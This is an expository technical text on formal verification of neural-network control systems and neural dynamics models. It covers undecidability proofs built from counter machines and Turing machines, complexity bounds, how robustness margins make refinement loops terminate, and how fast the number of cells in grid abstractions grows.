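Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no program can decide, for every such system, whether it can reach a given set of target states. In these systems, a neural network controls a plant, which is the physical system being steered. The plant in their proof takes the network's output as its next state, so the system follows $x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$, the same formula as a neural dynamics model.

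The proof builds a ReLU network that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, the simple kind of program used to prove the undecidability of hybrid automata. The network's state consists of the current line $p$ of the program and the two counters. It stores each counter directly as a whole number, whereas the hybrid proof encodes the counters as clock readings.

For each line $\ell$ of the program, the network needs a signal $a_\ell$ that is 1 when $p = \ell$ and 0 otherwise. Since $p$ is always a whole number, three ReLU neurons are enough:

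$$a_\ell = \max(0,\; p-\ell+1) - 2\max(0,\; p-\ell) + \max(0,\; p-\ell-1)$$

A small block of neurons then carries out the instruction on that line. Writing $a$ for $a_\ell$ and $c$ for the counter that the instruction uses, these formulas do the work:

| Instruction on line $\ell$ | New line | New counter |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to $c$ | $p + a$ | $c + a$ |
| Subtract 1 from $c$, stopping at 0 | $p + a$ | $\max(0,\; c - a)$ |
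| If $c = 0$, jump to line $m$ | $p + a + (m - \ell - 1)\max(0,\; a - c)$ | $c$ |

The jump works because $\max(0,\; a - c)$ is 1 only when the line is active and the counter is zero. In that case the new line is $\ell + 1 + (m - \ell - 1) = m$. If the line is active but the counter is not zero, the program moves to the next line. When the line is not active, $a$ is 0 and every formula returns its input unchanged.

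A program with $k$ lines, the last of which is the stop instruction, has $k-1$ blocks, which all run in parallel. The sum of their outputs is $k-1$ copies of the input plus the change made by the active block. The output layer subtracts $k-2$ copies of the input, which leaves the input plus the change. On the stop line no block is active, so the state does not change.

In one three-line program, line 0 adds 1 to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is zero, and line 2 stops. The network's states are $(0,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,2,0)$ and so on. The second counter is always zero, so the program never reaches line 2. This network is easy to prove safe using two cells, one for line 0 and one for line 1, both with the second counter fixed at zero. But longer programs can be as hard to predict as any computation.

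The network starts at $(0,0,0)$, and the bad states are those in which $p$ is the number of the stop line. The run enters a bad state if and only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether a program halts for every program. Reachability is therefore undecidable for networks with three inputs and outputs, six hidden layers, integer weights and a single start point. Only the number of neurons per layer grows with the program.

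Even one hidden layer is enough for undecidability if the number of inputs may grow. Schilling and Zimmermann place the original network's hidden layers side by side in one wide layer, so that each application of the wide network computes the next layer of the original. Seven applications compute one application of the original. A marker that cycles through seven extra coordinates shows when a calculation is complete, so a half-finished result can't count as reaching the bad states.

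The idea goes back to at least 1991, when Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their proof used ReLU neurons with outputs capped at 1. In 1996 Heikki Hyötyniemi encoded two-counter machines in recurrent ReLU networks. Schilling and Zimmermann describe the value of their own encoding as mainly pedagogical.

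Like the theorem for hybrid automata, this one implies that no sound refinement loop can terminate on every ReLU dynamics model, and that some safe models have no safety proof made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. The earlier argument still applies because a ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, so a program can check any such proof exactly.

For the same reason, a program can compute the successors of a region exactly, so a step-by-step search eventually finds any violation. Reachability for ReLU models is therefore semi-decidable.

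Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a wider class using Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite strings. They write each real number as an infinite string of binary digits. Sälzer and colleagues had already shown that such an automaton can check whether a network maps one string to another. Joining copies of the automaton end to end gives an automaton for $k$ steps, and a standard test shows whether it accepts any run from a start state to a bad one. The method also covers plants that switch between linear maps, which can express the dynamics of adaptive cruise control.

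### Bounded states and bounded steps

The counters in this construction can grow without limit, but a robot's joint angles and speeds are bounded. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that the problem remains when the state is bounded. For any Turing machine, they construct a network that maps the four-dimensional cube $[0,1]^4$ to itself, has at most four neurons in any layer, and simulates the machine when applied repeatedly. The number of applications is proportional to the machine's running time.

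A Turing machine works on an endless tape of symbols, which the network has to store as numbers between 0 and 1. Treating the tape as binary digits fails because the tapes 0111… and 1000… both stand for 1/2, and reading off the leading digit requires a jump at 1/2, which a continuous network can't make.

Bournez and colleagues instead use base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, an encoding that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag. A 0 on the tape becomes 1, and a 1 becomes 3. A number with leading digit 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one with leading digit 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The network can use the gap between them for a steep ramp that goes from 1 to 3:

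$$\mathrm{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\max(0,\; x - 1/2) - 8\max(0,\; x - 3/4)$$

The tape 101, for example, becomes the digits 3, 1, 3, or $3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64$. The ramp returns the leading digit, 3. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting that digit leaves $7/16$, which is the tape 01. Dividing by 4 and adding $d/4$ adds a digit $d$ to the front.

One coordinate holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, in reverse order. Another holds the tape from the head onwards, with the machine's internal state stored in its first few digits. Moving the head transfers a digit from one coordinate to the other. A third coordinate is scratch space.

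The fourth is a validity coordinate, which Bournez and colleagues need because engineers specify initial states as boxes, and almost no point in a box encodes a valid tape. The number 1/8, for instance, is 0.02 in base 4, and neither digit is allowed. The network might still reach the bad states from such a point, for reasons unrelated to the machine. A preliminary layer can't fix this by converting the points in the box to valid tapes, because the set of numbers that encode valid tapes has a gap between any two of its members. Any continuous map from a box into that set therefore sends every point to the same tape.

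So the network checks instead of converting. Before each step, it calculates an error that is zero if the leading digits are 1 or 3 and the machine's state is valid, and positive otherwise. Each shift brings a new digit to the front, so the network checks every digit before the machine uses it. The validity coordinate keeps the largest error so far. Starting from 1/8, the error is 1/2, so the coordinate rises to 1/2 and never falls. Bournez and colleagues count a state as bad only if this coordinate is 0, which excludes every run that started from a meaningless tape.

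This construction shows how the difficulty depends on the number of steps. The result also depends on how the step bound $T$ is written, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A bound of one million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary.

| Steps that the claim covers | Complexity for ReLU networks of width 4 |
|---|---|
| One | NP-complete |
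| Up to $T$, in unary | NP-complete |
| Up to $T$, in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Any number | Undecidable |

In the unary case, the pattern of active neurons over all $T$ steps is short enough to serve as a checkable solution, as it was for a single application. In the binary case, that pattern can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. The hardest problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while for NP-complete problems this is only widely believed.

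All these results hold when the initial and bad states form boxes with rational corners. In the undecidable case, the initial box is a single point, so the validity coordinate matters mainly in the bounded cases, where the search covers a box of possible tapes.

The problem is undecidable even for a single fixed network. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any other machine from a description on their tape. Applying the construction to one of these gives a fixed network of width 4, and no algorithm can decide, for every rational start point, whether that network ever enters its bad states. Restricting attention to small models therefore doesn't avoid undecidability by itself.

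For neural ODEs, the result is weaker. Computers usually solve differential equations in small steps, and Bournez and colleagues consider a splitting method, which advances by following simpler parts of the equation one after another. They construct a five-dimensional neural ODE whose computed sequence of states simulates a Turing machine, and the same hierarchy of difficulty applies to that sequence. The extra dimension is needed because they use leaky ReLU, which has a small slope where ReLU is flat. However, their steps have length 1, so the computed states can differ substantially from the true solution. The rate of change in their construction also depends on time, unlike in $dx/dt = N(x)$. They leave open whether the exact solution of such an equation, with a continuous piecewise-affine right-hand side, can simulate a Turing machine.

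### Smooth activations

Many dynamics models use smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid, which do not divide the input space into regions where the network is affine. Both functions involve the exponential, so checking even one application of the network exactly means solving inequalities that contain exponentials.

A program can calculate the network's largest output over a box to any precision, which settles every case in which that output differs from the constant $c$. If the two are exactly equal, the program can calculate more digits forever without confirming it. Settling these cases requires a way to recognise exact equality between expressions built from exponentials. Alfred Tarski asked whether any algorithm can decide all statements about the real numbers with the exponential function, and the question is still open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that such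 an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. In 2023 Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz proved that, for a particular set of piecewise-smooth activations, deciding whether a network meets its specification is equivalent to Tarski's problem.

The termination argument of Elboher and colleagues fails here for a single application of the network. The refinement loop could still return to the original network after finitely many splits, but nobody knows whether an exact verifier is guaranteed to terminate on that network.

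A tolerance removes this obstacle. Bournez and colleagues consider a version in which the program must answer "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of the bad states and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. For tanh, sigmoid and most other common activations, this problem is NP-complete at width 6, both for one application of the network and for multiple steps when the step bound is written in unary. When the step bound is written in binary, they leave the lower bound on the problem's complexity open, because errors could grow so much that the calculation would need a doubly exponential number of digits.

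### Built by hand

All these undecidable networks are artificial. Schilling and Zimmermann choose every weight so that the network executes a program, and Bournez and colleagues choose theirs so that the network simulates a Turing machine. Neither paper proves anything about trained networks. Bournez and colleagues list these among their open problems and say that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

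There is some reason to expect trained models to be easier. The construction of Bournez and colleagues multiplies a number by 4 whenever it removes a digit from the tape, which also multiplies any error in that number by 4. An error of about $2^{-53}$, the size of rounding error in double-precision arithmetic, grows to 1/2 after 26 consecutive removals. The simulation needs exact real numbers, which no physical machine has, but how noise affects the theorem is a separate question. Bournez and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that non-expansive networks, which never move two states further apart, fall outside the undecidable and NEXP-complete cases. Some architectures enforce this property during training.

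Even if they are right, a refinement loop could run forever on such networks. The rotation of the plane and the halving map are both non-expansive, yet refinement can diverge on each. Non-expansiveness may make the question decidable, but to terminate, the loop would also need suitable cells and splitting rules.

A verifier also can't tell from a list of weights whether a network was trained. The hand-built networks are ReLU networks, so a tool that accepts any ReLU network has to accept them too. Guaranteeing that a loop finishes on trained models would require a checkable condition that these models meet and a proof that the condition makes the loop stop. One candidate for a single application is a limit on the number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive, since Sälzer and Lange show that the single-application question is solvable in polynomial time when the number of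 ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. Such a limit doesn't help with unlimited steps, because the network with $2^k$ pieces after $k$ steps has only one neuron that can switch.

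## When is the loop certain to stop?

A refinement loop is certain to stop if the system would stay safe even when pushed slightly off course at every step, and if the loop keeps splitting the right cells. This holds for both ReLU and smooth networks. For some networks, an engineer can check much of the condition from the weights.

A disturbed run of size $e$ is a sequence of states in which each state lies within distance $e$ of the point where the network sends the previous one:

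$$\lVert x_{k+1} - N(x_k)\rVert \le e$$

A system is robustly safe if, for some fixed $e > 0$, no run with disturbances of size $e$ goes from an initial state to a bad state. The largest such $e$ is the system's robustness margin.

### Why small cells are enough

Suppose the states fill a bounded region that $N$ maps into itself. Divide the region into finitely many cells, each with diameter at most $d$, so that the initial states and the bad states each consist of whole cells. Consider any path in the abstraction from an initial cell to a bad cell, $C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k$.

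1. The arrow from $C_i$ to $C_{i+1}$ exists because some state $y_i$ in $C_i$ has its next state $N(y_i)$ in $C_{i+1}$.
2. The following arrow leaves from a state $y_{i+1}$, which also lies in $C_{i+1}$. Two points in the same cell are at most $d$ apart, so $y_{i+1}$ is within $d$ of $N(y_i)$.
3. The sequence $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, N(y_{k-1})$ is therefore a disturbed run of size $d$ from an initial state to a bad state.

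If the system is safe under disturbances of size $e$ and $d \le e$, there is no such run. The abstraction then has no path to a bad cell, which proves the system safe for all time.

In practice, the arrows come from a box that encloses the cell's image. If every point of the box is within $r$ of a true successor, the jumps in the disturbed run can be as large as $d + r$, so the proof requires $d + r \le e$. For a ReLU network, a program can compute the box by passing the cell's bounds through the network one layer at a time. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, this gives $r \le Ld$, where $L$ is the product of each layer's largest row sum of absolute weights. Any $d \le e/(1+L)$ is therefore small enough.

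A refinement loop splits only cells on a counterexample path, not the whole region. Suppose that in each round it halves the widest cell on the path across its longest side and recomputes the arrows of both halves. By the argument above, every spurious path contains a cell wider than $e/(1+L)$, so each round splits a cell wider than that. Repeatedly halving a bounded region produces only finitely many such cells, and the loop splits each at most once, so it stops.

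The loop doesn't need the value of $e$ for this to work, but the cells on the counterexample paths and the errors in their successors must keep shrinking. Neither condition held when the loop diverged earlier on the halving map on $[-1,1]$, because the cell next to the bad states stayed wider than 1/2 and the loop never recomputed its spurious arrow. Halving cells and recomputing arrows would have finished the proof, since that system is safe under any disturbance up to 1/4.

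For neural ODEs, the abstraction must enclose continuous motion instead of a single step. One method splits the state space into pieces and bounds each variable's rate of change by an interval on each piece. The loop in Jha's *Numerical Simulation guided Lazy Abstraction Refinement for Nonlinear Hybrid Automata* builds abstractions this way, relying on an earlier theorem that such approximations come as close as desired to the original system when the pieces are small enough.

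Robustness also helps confirm real counterexamples. Jha's loop simulates a suspected counterexample numerically, with a known bound on the error. If the simulated run meets every switching condition by a margin larger than that bound, a real run follows the same path, and the loop can report the violation.

### Three small systems

Let the halving map $x \mapsto x/2$ act on the region $[-1,1]$, starting in $[1/2,1]$. The worst disturbance pushes the state down by $e$ at every step, so $x$ becomes $x/2 - e$. The state then decreases towards $-2e$ but never reaches it.

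If the bad states are those with $x \le 0$, no positive $e$ is small enough to keep the system safe. With $e = 0.01$, a run from 0.5 goes through 0.24, 0.11, 0.045 and 0.0125, then falls below zero on the fifth step. If the bad states are those with $x \le -0.1$, the system is safe for every $e$ below 0.05. Here $L = 1/2$, so any grid with cells up to $0.05/1.5 \approx 0.033$ wide proves it safe.

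Robust safety is sufficient for a finite proof but not necessary. When the bad states are $x \le 0$, the two cells $x > 0$ and $x \le 0$ still form a valid proof. A tool that widens every enclosure by a fixed amount to cover rounding errors can't find this proof, because its abstraction includes every run with disturbances of up to that amount. Such a tool can only prove safety for systems that tolerate disturbances at least that large.

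A system can stay far from its bad states without being robustly safe. The rotation of the plane from earlier never comes within 3 units of its bad state, (3, 3). But a disturbance that pushes the state outwards by $e$ at every step moves it far enough out after about $3.2/e$ steps, and can then steer it to (3, 3). The rotation is therefore not robustly safe for any $e > 0$, which fits the earlier finding that no finite collection of polygons proves it safe.

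The two ideas do agree when the network is a strict contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a factor $c < 1$. A disturbed run is then at most $e$ away from the undisturbed run after one step, $e + ce$ after two, and always less than

$$\frac{e}{1-c}$$

If the true runs keep a distance $m$ from the bad states, the system is safe under every disturbance up to $m(1-c)$. For the halving map, $c = 1/2$ and $m = 0.1$, so this bound is again 0.05. Multiplying the rotation by 0.99 makes it a contraction that tolerates disturbances of about 0.03, and a grid of small squares can then prove it safe.

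For a ReLU network, the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the largest factor by which each can stretch a vector) is an upper bound on $c$, so an engineer can check contraction from the weights. The distance $m$ is harder to find, but it only has to be positive for the loop to terminate. However, every run of a strict contraction settles at the same point, which suits a model of a damped arm returning to rest but not one of a walking robot, which has to keep moving.

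### The region has to be bounded

The proof needs a bounded region because finitely many small cells can't cover an unbounded one. On an unbounded region, reachability can be undecidable even for robust programs. For example, a program that stores two counters and rounds each to the nearest whole number before every step ignores any disturbance smaller than 1/2. Such programs can still simulate every two-counter machine, so their reachability is undecidable. A ReLU network can't round infinitely many numbers this way, because it has finitely many affine pieces. If a model was trained on a limited range of states, an engineer can keep the region bounded by treating any exit from that range as a bad state.

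### How robustness changes what a program can decide

Several researchers developed this idea for hybrid systems long before anyone applied it to trained networks. Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) gave a method for proving that linear and polynomial hybrid systems are safe. The method can fail only when safety depends on the complete absence of noise.

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, extended the result to four kinds of system, including linear hybrid automata and piecewise affine maps, which apply a different affine rule in each polyhedral region. They say that one state is reachable from another under infinitesimal noise if a disturbed run connects them for every noise level $e > 0$. They call a system robust if this relation is the same as ordinary reachability.

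Without noise, a program can confirm that a state is reachable by following runs for long enough. Asarin and Bouajjani prove that under infinitesimal noise, a program can eventually confirm that a state is unreachable. In a robust system, reachability is the same with and without infinitesimal noise, so a program can run the two searches side by side until one succeeds. Reachability is therefore decidable for robust systems.

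They explain the mechanism with a Turing machine. Before each step, noise may rewrite any tape symbol more than $n$ places from the head. The machine can then rely only on the $2n+1$ symbols around the head, so it has finitely many situations to distinguish, and a program can search them all. Noise has a similar effect on the Turing-machine networks of Bournez and colleagues, where a disturbance of one millionth scrambles the tape's base-4 digits after about the tenth.

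But noise alone doesn't make reachability decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani take a machine that uses more and more tape whenever it fails to accept, add a new symbol, and change the rules so that the machine accepts only when it reads that symbol. If the original machine accepts, it uses only a finite stretch of tape, so noise beyond that stretch has no effect and the altered machine rejects. If the original runs forever, its head eventually reaches the noisy part of the tape, where noise may have written the new symbol. So the altered machine accepts under infinitesimal noise exactly when the original doesn't accept, which no algorithm can decide in general.

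The problem is decidable because small disturbances are guaranteed not to change the answer. This guarantee also explains an apparent conflict with *Robust undecidability of timed and hybrid systems* (2000), which proves that reachability-type questions remain undecidable for rectangular automata that can't distinguish sufficiently similar trajectories. Asarin and Bouajjani attribute the difference to a small change in the definition of noise. Their noise disturbs the system at every step, so errors can accumulate and destroy stored information, whereas the noise in the 2000 paper blurs whole trajectories.

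Mike Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network with a bounded state space that must work reliably under noise of a fixed size can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce a broad class of analog computers, including neural networks, to the power of finite automata. Noise makes nearby states indistinguishable, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many states that can be reliably told apart. These results don't show that a verifier will finish quickly, because the finite automaton may be very large.

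A problem is quasi-decidable if some algorithm gives only correct answers and halts on every robust instance, though it may run forever on the rest. Ratschan (2015) presented this idea as a way around undecidability in a lecture on verifying systems that combine computers with physical processes. In an earlier paper, he proved that safety is quasi-decidable for nonlinear hybrid systems.

For a neural dynamics model on a bounded region, a program can get a similar guarantee by alternating between refining the abstraction and simulating runs from more and more starting points with increasing precision, looking for one that certainly enters the bad states. The refinement stops if the model is robustly safe, and the simulation stops if some run from a small region of starting points enters the interior of the set of bad states. This also works for tanh networks. The open question about the exponential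 function, which prevented a guarantee for exact verifiers, matters only in borderline cases.

### Proving that a system reaches its target

A similar result holds for the question of whether a system reaches a desired state, such as a robot arriving at its charging station. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. It defines a robust part of this logic in which claims to be proved must use strict inequalities such as $x > 0$, and assumptions must use weak ones such as $x \ge 0$.

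This rules out claims that an arbitrarily small change can make false, such as $-x^2 \ge x^2$, which holds only at $x = 0$. A controller in this language can't test whether $x$ equals $v$ exactly, but it can test whether $x$ is within 0.1 of $v$, which is closer to what a real sensor can do. Formulas don't have to mention the size of a disturbance, because a true strict inequality stays true under a small enough change.

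Their main theorem is that every true claim of this kind about reaching a target has a proof. This is difficult because the number of steps a system needs may have no limit. But for each $n$, the starting states that reach the target within $n$ steps form an open set, meaning that all states close enough to one of them also reach it within $n$ steps. If the starting states fill a closed, bounded region and all reach the target eventually, then a single $n$ works for all of them. Under the halving map, for instance, every state in $[1/2, 1]$ is below 0.1 within four steps. A proof therefore needs to consider only a fixed number of steps, and it can replace any differential equation with short straight-line steps that have an explicit error bound.

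The theorem does not cover safety over unlimited time. Abou El Wafa and Platzer exclude claims that something holds after every number of repetitions of a loop, because such claims can express statements about all whole numbers, and no proof system can prove all the true statements of this kind. They name safety as a promising direction for further work. The grid argument avoids this obstacle by assuming a fixed robustness margin on a bounded region. Abou El Wafa and Platzer's restriction on formulas doesn't ensure such a margin over unlimited time.

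### Automata on which the loop always stops

For some classes of systems, the loop stops whether or not the system is robust. Prabhakar and colleagues prove this for initialized rectangular automata, the class with fixed rate intervals and resets for which reachability is decidable. They use smaller hybrid automata as abstractions, rather than finite graphs.

One version of the loop merges modes and switches, then separates some of them when a counterexample is spurious. Because the set of modes is finite, this can happen only finitely often, and at worst the loop returns to the original automaton, where a model checker can decide the property. Another version drops variables or divides the constants that limit them by a whole number, rounding outwards. Each refinement restores a variable or replaces the divisor with a smaller factor, which can also happen only finitely often. The neuron-merging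 loop of Elboher and colleagues stops because it, too, can refine only finitely many times.

For rectangular automata that are not initialized, Prabhakar and colleagues use an abstraction much like the disturbed runs above. Where a variable should keep its value through a switch, they divide its range into small intervals and let it jump to any value in the same interval. This makes the automaton initialized but adds a disturbance no larger than the interval's width.

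To refute a spurious counterexample, the loop has to make the intervals small enough to separate two closed, bounded sets of states. In the paper's worked example, one set is the point $(-1, 0)$ and the other is a triangle at distance $\sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$ from it. The example divides the plane into squares with sides of 1/2, whose diagonal is exactly $\sqrt2/2$, so one square still touches both sets at opposite corners. The squares should be slightly smaller.

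Two such sets that don't meet are always a positive distance apart, so each round can succeed. But these distances may shrink towards zero over successive rounds, which is why Prabhakar and colleagues guarantee termination only when such an automaton is unsafe. If the automaton stays safe under jumps of some fixed size, intervals shorter than that size are enough to prove it safe.

Trained networks generally lack the structure of a rectangular automaton. In a neural ODE, each variable's rate of change depends on the current values of the others, which a rectangular automaton doesn't allow.

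### Does undecidability matter in practice?

One view is that undecidability comes from assuming a precision that nature doesn't have. Fränzle calls the cases where his method fails pathological and practically uninteresting. Abou El Wafa and Platzer note that researchers often attribute the difficulty of hybrid systems to excessive precision, since real systems always involve some error. Asarin and Bouajjani describe the belief that undecidability never occurs in "real" systems as a folklore conjecture, and consider the question richer than earlier attempts to formalize it.

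Bournez and colleagues report that verifiers slow down rapidly as the integration time of a neural ODE grows, and call this "an intrinsic complexity-theoretic phenomenon and not a solver artifact". They argue that integration time plays the same role as the running time of a Turing machine, so no improvement in verifiers can remove the slowdown.

Their undecidability theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because the simulation works only from an exactly encoded tape. They say themselves that it is not a robustness result. Their complexity result is harder to dismiss, since checking a bounded number of steps remains NP-complete even with a tolerance. But that tolerance applies to the boundary of the bad states, and the network still computes each step without disturbance.

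When a disturbance is allowed at every step, the cell size in the grid proof depends on the robustness margin and on how far the network stretches distances, but not on the number of steps. The same grid works for ten steps or a thousand. So if a verifier slows down on a robustly safe model because it chains together more and more copies of the network, the slowdown comes at least partly from its method.

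The evidence for the slowdown is also indirect. Bournez and colleagues cite two papers on neural network verifiers for it, and elsewhere cite the same papers for the claim that the computation required grows with a network's depth.

None of the theorems on robustness shows that the systems people build, or the networks they train, are robustly safe. Even when a system is robustly safe, its margin may be too small for the proof to be practical. If the bad states of the halving map begin at $-10^{-9}$, the margin is only $5 \times 10^{-10}$, and a uniform grid fine enough for the proof would have billions of cells.

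The theorems support the first view on whether a loop can finish, but they do not establish how long it takes. The more useful view for a particular model depends on the size of its robustness margin.

### Nobody knows the margin beforehand

A user who knew the margin could calculate the necessary cell size, build the grid once and get a proof. The margin is usually unknown. A loop that is still running may be about to finish, may be working on a system with a tiny margin, or may never stop because the margin is zero. The system may also be unsafe, with a violation that takes many steps to appear.

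No general test can tell these cases apart in advance. The results of Asarin and Bouajjani imply that no algorithm can decide, for every piecewise affine map and every pair of states, whether one state remains unreachable from the other at some positive disturbance size. Abou El Wafa and Platzer also note that it is hard to know whether a claim in their logic is robustly true or robustly false.

An unfinished refinement run still gives an upper bound on the margin. Each surviving counterexample is a disturbed run of the model whose jumps are no larger than the widest cell on its path plus the successor error. If every cell on the path is at most 0.01 wide and the successor error is at most 0.005, some sequence of disturbances no larger than 0.015 leads to a bad state, so the margin, if there is one, is below 0.015. The unfinished run gives no positive lower bound, so it can't show whether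 another day of refinement would be enough.

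## How fast does the number of abstract states grow?

On a uniform grid, the number of abstract states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the network stretches distances, the number also grows exponentially with the number of steps the proof covers. A refinement loop that is guaranteed to terminate may therefore need more states than any computer can store.

### Counting the cells of a uniform grid

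Suppose the states fill the cube $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. Dividing each axis into intervals of width $h$ gives $h^{-d}$ cells. Let distance again be the largest difference in any coordinate, so that two points in the same cell are at most $h$ apart. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most by which one step can stretch distances:

$$\lVert N(x)-N(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

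Take a path $C_0, C_1, \dots, C_T$ in the abstraction that starts in an initial cell. Suppose the arrows are exact, so that for each $i < T$ some state $y_i$ in $C_i$ has its next state in $C_{i+1}$. Now follow the true run from $y_0$.

1. After one step the run is in $C_1$, so it is within $h$ of every point in $C_1$.
2. The path may leave $C_1$ from a different point, up to $h$ away from the run. The network stretches this gap to at most $Lh$, and the width of $C_2$ adds another $h$. The run is therefore within $h + Lh$ of every point in $C_2$.
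3. Each later step multiplies the gap by at most $L$ and adds another $h$.

After $T$ steps, the path has strayed from the true run by at most

$$h\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1})$$

Suppose all true runs stay at least $m$ away from the bad states for $T$ steps, and the initial states fill whole cells. If the expression above is smaller than $m$, no path of up to $T$ steps can end in a bad cell. So $h$ must be below $m$ divided by the sum in brackets, and the number of cells is about

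$$\left(\frac{1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}}{m}\right)^d$$

With four state variables and a safety margin of 0.1, the numbers come out as follows:

| $L$ | Steps $T$ | Sum in brackets | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any number | below 2 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | $10^8$ |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $10^{12}$ |
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,575 | $1.2 \times 10^{28}$ |

When $L = 2$, each extra step multiplies the count by about $2^4 = 16$. When $L = 0.5$, the network shrinks old errors faster than the grid adds new ones, so the same 160,000 cells prove safety for all time. Halving the margin multiplies the count by 16 in every row.

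Real tools need more cells than this because they overapproximate the transitions between cells. If a tool encloses each successor set in a box that overshoots by up to $2h$, each step adds $3h$ to the gap instead of $h$. The cells must then be one third as wide, so a four-dimensional model needs 81 times as many.

The bound is sufficient, but many systems need far fewer cells because $L$ is a worst case over all places and directions. The loop proved the one-neuron network safe with four abstract states, even though the network has $L = 4$. The stretching may also affect only one variable. Suppose the four variables evolve independently, one with $L = 2$ and three with $L = 0.5$. A grid with 10,230 intervals on the first axis and 20 on each of the others is then enough for ten steps, and it has about $8 \times 10^7$ cells instead of $10^{16}$.

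A robustly safe system also has a grid that works for every $T$, by the disturbance argument. If its robustness margin is 0.001, a grid of $10^{12}$ cells is enough even when $L = 2$. The formula above is useful when the margin is unknown or zero.

### Contracting systems

A grid abstraction can prove safety. If the system brings states closer together, the abstraction can also be approximately equivalent to the concrete system, so an abstract path into a bad state is informative about the concrete system too.

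Approximate bisimulation relaxes the exact matching of ordinary bisimulation. It pairs concrete states with grid points at most $\varepsilon$ away. Each step from either member of a pair must have a matching step from the other, and the two resulting states must also be paired.

If each step shrinks distances by a factor $c < 1$, the required grid follows in a few lines. Pair a state $x$ with a grid point $q$ whenever they are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. One step brings them to within $c\varepsilon$ of each other. The model then rounds the successor of $q$ to a grid point, which moves it by at most $\eta$. The new pair is close enough if $c\varepsilon + \eta \le \varepsilon$, or

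$$\eta \le (1-c)\,\varepsilon$$

If the model reaches a bad state, some true run therefore comes within $\varepsilon$ of that state.

Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, prove a theorem of this kind for systems that switch between several differential equations. They assume that any two trajectories converge if they follow the same sequence of switches. They measure how far apart two trajectories are with a Lyapunov function, which shrinks at a known rate, rather than with plain distance.

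The number of abstract states depends heavily on how fast trajectories converge. One published example is a voltage-raising circuit whose two state variables are the current in a coil and the voltage on a capacitor. The distance between its trajectories shrinks by only about 0.7% per sampling period, so the grid spacing $\eta$ must be 145 times smaller than the precision $\varepsilon$. A precision of 2.6 needs only 85 grid points but is useless, because the region of interest is 0.4 by 0.1. A precision of 0.026 needs 642,001 states, and building that model and computing a controller for it took less than a minute in MATLAB. With four variables, the same slow convergence and a precision of 0.1, the formula gives about $4 \times 10^{12}$ cells, compared with 160,000 for a system that halves the distance between trajectories every sampling period.

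Their second example has 7,696,008 states, eight for each of the grid's 962,001 points. The system has two modes and must stay in each for at least four sampling periods, so each grid point has a separate state for every combination of mode and elapsed time.

Strong friction and a long sampling period can make the state count very small. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, model a pendulum with 25 states at a precision of 0.25. They sample it every two seconds, which is long enough for any gap between two trajectories to shrink to less than a tenth of its initial size. But the precision guarantee holds only at the sampling times. The model also uses torques spaced 0.00015 apart, which gives 20,001 possible inputs and about half a million state-input pairs.

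Without convergence, approximate bisimulation can fail at every precision. Pola and colleagues use the equation $dx/dt = x$ on the whole real line, where the gap between any two states grows exponentially. A model with countably many states must pair some abstract state with two different real numbers. These numbers eventually move more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so no abstract state can be within $\varepsilon$ of both. A one-way abstraction may still prove such a system safe. If its runs start at $x \ge 1$ and the bad states are $x \le 0$, two cells are enough.

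### Splitting only where it matters

A refinement loop doesn't have to build the whole grid. On some systems, splitting only the cells that cause trouble reduces the count enormously.

Take the halving map $x \mapsto x/2$ on $[-1,1]$ again, starting in $[1/2,1]$, with bad states $x \le -0.1$. Suppose the cells are closed intervals, and the program draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever the image of the first touches the second, even at an endpoint. Tools that round outwards to cover numerical errors behave similarly. The first abstraction has two cells, $[-1,0]$ and $[0,1]$. The image of $[0,1]$ is $[0,1/2]$, which touches $[-1,0]$ at 0, so the abstraction contains a path into a bad cell.

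Splitting the upper cell doesn't help, because the piece next to 0 still touches the cell below. So the loop repeatedly halves the cell just below 0, producing $[-1/2,0]$, $[-1/4,0]$, $[-1/8,0]$ and $[-1/16,0]$. The last contains no bad state, since $-1/16$ is greater than $-0.1$. Its image, $[-1/32,0]$, touches only that cell and $[0,1]$, so no path reaches a bad cell. The final abstraction has six cells. A uniform grid made by halving every cell needs 32, because with 16 the cell just below 0 is $[-1/8,0]$, which still contains bad states.

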